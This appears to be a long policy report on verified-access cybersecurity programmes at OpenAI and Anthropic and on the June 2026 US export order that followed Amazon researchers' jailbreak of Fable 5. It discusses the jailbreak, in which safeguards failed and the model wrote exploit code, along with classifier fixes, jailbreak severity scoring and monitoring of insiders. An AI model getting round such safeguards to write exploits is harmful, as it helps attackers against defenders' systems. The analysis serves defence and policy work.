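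OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model's training still made it refuse nearly all of them. An identity check that only switches off a filter cannot unlock this kind of work, so OpenAI trained separate models for it. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for the more routine work OpenAI intends it for, such as analysing malware. But GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses very little, so protection depends mostly on admitting the right customers and monitoring what they do.

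### The limits on Astra

OpenAI became more cautious with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working exploits for them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was its first model at this level. In one assessment, Astra had built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

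Astra went on general release two days later, but only a small group of testers got its most advanced security features. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended. It planned to extend the features to Daybreak Blue once it had adjusted them.

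Checks on users can also tighten restrictions. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from some users than from others, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the stricter setting applies to users flagged as potentially high risk. A customer can therefore be refused help because of her record when an unknown user would get it.

By late November, Daybreak Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only if they belonged to an organisation that also had Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. OpenAI does not take individual applications for Red, so an independent researcher normally has to choose between the strongest models with ordinary safeguards and a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Sol, with looser ones. The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

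An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check, and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Approval takes effect only when the user turns Daybreak on for a request, which keeps the looser safeguards away from work that does not need them. Organisations must also keep Daybreak out of anything their customers use.

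### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, so that they could repair critical software before others got models with similar abilities. It also ran a Cyber Verification Program for its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. According to the security company Cycode, which joined this programme, prohibited uses stayed blocked for everyone, but approved members could do high-risk dual-use work.

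Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had only one level of approval. Anthropic's email to a successful applicant on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), states that basic penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker against a consenting organisation) and bug bounty hunting would no longer be blocked by default on the named account. Members who wanted Mythos needed a place in Glasswing.

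In August, as another way to reach more defenders, Anthropic had Mythos 5 run the scans in Claude Security, a tool for business customers, without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. A product that only accepts a customer's code and returns suggested repairs gives such a user much less opportunity to do this. Restricting access in this way reduces the need for identity checks, although a list of flaws is still useful to someone who has obtained another company's code.

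On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two schemes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Until then, only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026). The main rules below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

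| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
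| People per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The ban on stated malicious purposes stops only attackers who reveal their intent. The other bans also exclude some legitimate work, such as testing whether a client's website would survive a denial-of-service attack.

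Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and explain what work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. For current models, organisations from Project Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review.

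OpenAI had the more open programme in April, but by December the two companies' positions had partly reversed. Individuals can now get Anthropic's strongest security models with reduced safeguards through Defense Access, while OpenAI offers reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to organisations. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the tiers unlock different work.

Approval covers only computer security. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier, so a hospital that has passed the strictest security review gets no extra help with virology. Evidence that someone may test a server doesn't show that she may work with a pathogen, so a check on life scientists has to look for other evidence, such as a laboratory's biosafety approval and the nature of its research.

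### How a small testing firm applies

Suppose a two-year-old company has six penetration testers, serves mostly hospitals, and wants Claude to help write exploits. It needs Red Team Access, which requires an Enterprise account or an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers. Anthropic's cheaper Team plan only goes up to Defense Access.

An administrator applies through an online portal, entering the company's legal name, address and registration number and showing her passport or another physical photo ID. She may also have to take a live selfie with her phone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, employee badges and digital driving licences.

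Anthropic then wants proof that the firm does this work. One item is enough if it is in the firm's own name: a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or authority to assign numbers in that catalogue. A small firm with none of these must provide all of the following:

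- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certificate issuer's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. A criminal could register a company in a day, but to meet these requirements would have to wait a year and find two certified testers and some evidence of past work. Someone who bought an existing firm could skip much of that.

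The firm must also confirm that its staff use company email accounts, computers the firm controls, and logins that a fake website cannot capture. It must confirm that it limits the outside connections its systems can make and runs background checks on the people who will use the model. API keys, the passwords that let programs use the service, must expire within a week, and on Claude Console the firm must turn them off.

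As with Fable 5, it must also let Anthropic keep its data, unless it already has an exemption for the Mythos or Fable models.

While the firm waits for a decision, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies. After approval, the administrator assigns the access to a separate workspace and adds only members of the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down.

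Even then the firm cannot use its new access for hospitals, because the approval covers only work on its own systems. Work for clients requires another application, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm must describe the service, name a security contact, and have a company officer sign for it. Only its own staff may prompt the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Under OpenAI's simpler general rule, an approved organisation may test systems it does not own if it has explicit permission, but may not give its customers access to Daybreak.

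None of these documents shows that the next hospital to be tested has agreed to it. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The evidence it lists for outside firms is mostly about their record and qualifications. Neither company's published application requirements include technical proof of control over each target, such as placing a chosen file on the server. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require more confidence in "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized".

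A refused applicant can apply again after seven days and can keep using any lower tier that Anthropic has approved them for. Anthropic warns approved members that its safeguards, which it is still adjusting, will block some allowed work.

### Privacy and anonymous use

The check requires applicants to submit identity documents and selfies, which a contractor, Persona Identities, collects and stores for Anthropic. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records and can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. It promises not to train models on the records or share them for marketing, and to use them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. Its contracts also limit what its partners may do with the data. Anthropic may still share the data in response to valid legal demands.

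These promises reduce the risk of misuse by Anthropic, but they cannot prevent a leak at the contractor. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, shows that OpenAI has also used Persona for its security programme. A breach at Persona could affect applicants to both companies, who cannot change a leaked face or passport as easily as a password. It might also reveal who has access to permissive hacking models, which would help an attacker choose whose accounts to steal.

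Members of the programmes also cannot use the models anonymously. Data retention links a verified person or organisation to their requests, which may describe unrepaired flaws in an employer's systems. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), describes members as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. The loss of anonymity may deter people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a researcher who reports flaws under a pseudonym or someone who analyses her own government's spyware.

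The companies mainly reply that most people need no special access. Anthropic's general models still review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts for users without approval under the programme. But Anthropic uses identity checks elsewhere on Claude, including for what it calls routine platform integrity checks. The research company Forrester, in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects the checks to deter some attackers and make suspicious activity easier to trace. It also expects some users to move to services that do not check identity, or to run models on their own machines.

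Identity checks will drive away some legitimate users too, but criminals have a stronger reason to leave. If the alternative models are much weaker, pushing attackers towards them still reduces harm, though this benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve.

### Defenders left out

A strict filter can harm a defender who has not had time to get approval. In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Even a two-day review is slow during an attack, so organisations likely to need this help should apply before they are attacked. Small organisations are the least likely to have someone responsible for applying.

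Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. OpenAI does not offer individual Daybreak access in every region. Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation may not qualify because of the laws where it operates, or the chance that somebody will divert the capability or force the organisation to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. A company can therefore fail to qualify because of its government or customers, even if its staff are trustworthy.

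This caution is reasonable because a government that can compel a local firm to hand over its access can bypass the identity check. But defenders in such countries may face the most attacks, and they can do little about their own laws. In the top tier, a foreign operator must also accept a review that involves the US government. Anthropic has said it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including outside the United States.

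Some people fail these checks for technical reasons. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a bug bounty hunter named Alenezi wrote that OpenAI's check of his national ID and passport kept failing and starting over. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some users' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user who says he was affected wrote that he had had access for more than a month, but the new check found him ineligible. He said support staff told him they could not change the decision or restore his earlier approval.

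Posts like these cannot show how common such failures are, because people whose checks go smoothly have little reason to write. But OpenAI's rules confirm that support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Refusing to explain makes it harder for impostors to learn what to forge, but it may also leave honest applicants unsure what to correct. Anthropic at least offers a form for people whose identity check fails and another for people it has banned.

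Cost can also matter. Individuals applying to OpenAI need a paid plan and a compatible hardware key. OpenAI's contract for organisations makes the customer cover third parties' claims if anyone uses its access in breach of the terms, and removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. A large bank can insure against this liability more easily than a six-person firm.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations with limited security budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. The subsidies start in the United States, and OpenAI intends to extend them to partner countries. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Subsidies should help small American utilities most, but they don't help a researcher whose passport the identity check rejects or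 whose region is not eligible.

### Stolen accounts and verified insiders

An account with looser filters is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. An attacker may not need a false identity if he can take over the account of someone who has already passed the identity check. An ordinary password offers weak protection, because an attacker can collect it through a fake login page and use it immediately.

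Both programmes emphasise login security. A physical security key works only with the genuine site, so a user fooled by a fake page cannot hand over a working login. OpenAI made such keys compulsory for individual members from 1 October. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December, when it will also stop accepting long-lived API keys in that tier. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key is of little use elsewhere.

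OpenAI turns off password logins and ordinary email recovery for individual members, so anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. A login check also does not stop an attacker who controls a computer where the user is already logged in. Anthropic's higher tiers therefore also require the organisation to control its devices and limit their outside connections, and Specialized Access adds protection against malware.

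Identity checks are weakest against a verified insider, whose identity and job are both genuine. Background checks help only if the insider has a record. Anthropic's seat limits reduce the risk by giving fewer people access. In a hypothetical case where one approved person in 1,000 is willing to misuse the access, about 7% of full 75-person teams would include at least one such person, compared with about 2.5% of full 25-person teams. This difference shows why the most dangerous access should go to the smallest teams.

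After approval, the companies depend on monitoring and the threat of punishment. A filter may still stop an insider who asks for ransomware, but one who asks to penetration-test a company without its consent is harder to detect, because her requests look like her normal work. Retained data helps investigators after the victim complains. OpenAI's contract also requires customers to report suspected unauthorised use immediately, and its liability terms give them a financial reason to monitor their own staff.

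OpenAI uses the identity check alongside other safeguards, and its *Request Daybreak Access* describes the measures as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse." As one of the other safeguards, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training helps keep an honest tester's agent off servers outside the scope, but it does not stop a tester who lies about the scope.

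### The published figures

The companies have published more about the use of these programmes than about their misuse. In September OpenAI reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It also said its own staff had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain extra privileges in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. The kernel result is good evidence that the model is useful, though it came from OpenAI's employees rather than customers who had passed the identity check.

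*Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post on the October changes, credits Glasswing partners with finding 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic's own scanning with finding another 5,500. The post rightly warns that a verified flaw may not have been repaired. Until the software's owner fixes the flaw and users install the update, an attacker with a comparable model can find it too. Anthropic (2026) conceded two days after the October revision that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

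Neither company appears to have published how many people it turns away, how many of those are genuine defenders, or how often approved users are still wrongly blocked. There also seem to be no public figures for stolen accounts, insiders caught misusing their access, or members who lost access because of abuse. OpenAI's completion rates show that approval makes a large difference to what a customer can do. But to judge whether the checks admit the right customers, outsiders would need to know how often approved accounts are involved in attacks and how many attackers tried and failed to get one.

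## The June 2026 export order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Anthropic did not know the nationality of most Claude users, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a filter and promised the government earlier access to future models.

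### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The Commerce Department had already tested Fable 5 and found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking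 abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Shortly after 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as covering all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

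The letter was an "is informed" notice that bound only Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the export rules. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a German engineer in California use Fable 5 if she was on a work visa, but not if she had a green card.

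Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

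The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to some American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the other members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, which includes foreign organisations.

### What the Amazon report showed

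Officials and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was and how seriously Anthropic took it. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials say that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic dismissed the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official said the government had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

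A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The accounts of the timing are compatible, since about four hours passed between that call and the letter. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company refused, because that depends on what people said in private calls.

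The discovery itself is better documented publicly. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos 5.

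Anthropic had a stake in this result, but others broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in the report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The claim that the workaround opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities comes from unnamed officials.

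Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known. The company did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June. Writing exploits was among the tasks the filters were supposed to block completely, so they had arguably failed at their main job, even if this failure gave an attacker nothing new.

The comparison also can't show what else the technique might have made possible, so it was worth investigating further even if the known results were minor. Officials may reasonably have feared that a more dangerous jailbreak would soon follow. But Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, so a government that approved the release on those terms had little reason to treat the first minor one as an emergency.

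### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited the export rules on military intelligence, which allow the department to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for this concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

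The order could cover ordinary customers only if the export rules controlled the models and letting a person use them counted as an export. The rules control "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit the rules best. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any item whose development, production or use required them.

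It is even harder to show that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export, which can happen inside the United States, requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer. For users abroad, the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, but the model normally stays on American servers.

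The Commerce Department could reply that access exposes the technology indirectly, because a competitor can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, but the deemed export rule still excludes compiled code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make compiled code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer from Fable 5 a release. The analogy is imperfect, because distillation is a common way to train models while reconstructing source code is slow and difficult. But if distillation were the main concern, limiting the number of queries would address it much more directly than banning all use.

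Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the model's answers are controlled technology. If an answer contains information needed to use a controlled hacking tool, a foreign user who reads it has clearly received that information, so there has been a release. This could justify a control on dangerous answers, but most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

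The House of Representatives has also acted as though the department lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

Other lawyers doubted the order too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict use through a chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its customers, but it had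 little reason to try when it could face criminal charges if he was wrong.

The department may also have skipped a required procedure. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law before calling the models an emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Without published criteria, Anthropic could learn what would satisfy the government only by negotiating.

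### The suit by Legion

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and said the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports its claims that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the law on emergency economic powers and the law on agency decision-making allow. Legion argued, among other things, that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers law protects from control.

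Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, argued in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that any company building on American AI faces the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

A future order may escape review in the same way. A company that loses its main product has a strong reason to accept the government's terms within weeks, before a court can decide the case, and its customers lose their reason to sue once the product returns. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) takes this as a sign that cooperation may work faster than litigation. Cooperating is probably sound for one company, but if every company does it, the courts may never decide how far the department's power extends.

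### What ended the order

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the test supported lifting the order but also weakened the original case for it.

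The 99% figure applies to a single technique that Anthropic had already seen, so it is weak evidence of how the filters would handle a new one. Anthropic also said that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but not how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who asks for what the Amazon researchers got may therefore receive much the same result from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards block the request. The classifier fixed a weakness that worried the government, but it probably did little to reduce the help available to attackers, and it inconvenienced some ordinary programmers.

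Anthropic also committed to giving government evaluators expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help. It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this formalised what it already did.

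Early government access to models might prevent another such order if officials use it to agree with developers on acceptable flaws before a launch. But the government tested Fable 5 before its release, and the order still came three days after the release. Testing can't settle whether a model is safe enough to sell unless the developer and the government have agreed on what result counts as a failure.

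*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for both these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

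### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was, and neither the industry nor the government had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than other available tools, including weaker models;
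- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker would get, while the other two scores measure how soon real attacks might follow. The Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right, and probably low on breadth. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic told officials the technique was relatively simple. A simple way to get something that any model will provide is not very dangerous, so adding the four scores together would overstate the risk, and capability gain has to be weighted most heavily.

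Capability gain also changes over time. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an example from Anthropic's draft involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to identify the flaw before it became public in 2021 would have been a major gain for attackers. The same behaviour now counts as no gain because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

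This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one model adds. However, it allows each developer to excuse a weakness by pointing to its competitors' models. If several companies do this, their safeguards can all weaken without any jailbreak being scored as severe. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because nobody can recall them. A regulator that used the scale would also need to track how much help attackers can get from all models combined.

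Somebody also has to apply the scale. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Drawing on that experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he finds that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes at once for the most severe class, and it has opened a programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it still judges the submissions itself. Even with the scale, Amazon, Anthropic and the government might have scored the same report differently in June, and the government would have been free to ignore the result.

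### Nationality as a test of risk

Nationality is relevant to the threat that Lutnick named. Most Russian intelligence officers are Russian nationals, so screening out Russians would make their work harder. But hardly any foreign users are intelligence officers, and most come from neither Russia nor China. Anthropic was already trying to block access from adversary countries, as Axios reports, so the people newly covered by the order came largely from other countries.

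Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a million users, half of them foreign, and that 1,000 users are attackers, 800 of them foreign. A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would stop the 800 foreign attackers but not the 200 American ones. It would also lock out 499,200 honest people, or 624 for each attacker stopped. If half the foreign attackers passed as Americans, that ratio would double to 1,248. The filter in the earlier invented example blocked about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one.

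The best argument for covering friendly countries is that an adversary might get access through them. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that one of these additions was a South Korean telecommunications company suspected by officials of links to China. The company that press accounts named has denied any such link. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

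That is a reason to check organisations carefully, but it does not justify treating all foreigners alike. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Someone in Seoul or Seattle could share an account with a Chinese intelligence service, but a nationality rule would catch only the person in Seoul.

The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the people best able to fix a model's safeguards. Lutnick's 26 June exemption for these employees covered only Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5.

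Allied defenders lost the models too. The order took Mythos 5 away from companies and agencies that were using it to repair their own systems, but an attacker with another capable model could continue. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer than the American organisations that regained access on 26 June. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order made the government's programme to promote American AI abroad look irrelevant. If foreign companies respond by moving to open-weight models, American safeguards and export controls will apply to fewer of them.

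The order also failed to restrict American criminals. An American extortionist, for example, needed no licence and would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals "don't care whether they're allowed to export something". American criminals lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days only because Anthropic could not carry out the order as written and shut the model down worldwide.

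The government may have wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that it used export law because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. The sequence of events supports this reading, since officials first demanded that Anthropic take the models down altogether and turned to restrictions based on nationality only after it had failed to do so. One official also said that Fable 5 should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, a condition that has little to do with users' nationality. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a motive that fits the letter's wording, and the government may have had both aims.

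If the aim was a recall, the government should have had to present evidence that the model was too dangerous for Americans as well. Export law let it avoid doing so, and also let officials single out one company, even though Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but the Amazon report was weak evidence for it, because much weaker models could reproduce the report's results. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which made it harder for outsiders to trust the decision, although Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order.

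Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the wider policy as inconsistent. He pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was also allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. If the government was mainly worried about Chinese military intelligence, it would have to explain why it let China buy the chips but kept a Canadian legal technology team from using the chatbot.

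The next such order may be easier to obey. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality too. Checking passports would be a large task for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and harder still where a business builds Claude into its own product, because that business would also have to check its users. But a developer that had done it could cut off only foreigners. The June order inconvenienced so many American customers that the government had a strong reason to settle quickly, and it would have much less reason to do so if only foreigners lost access.

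## Government approval of releases under Executive Order 14409

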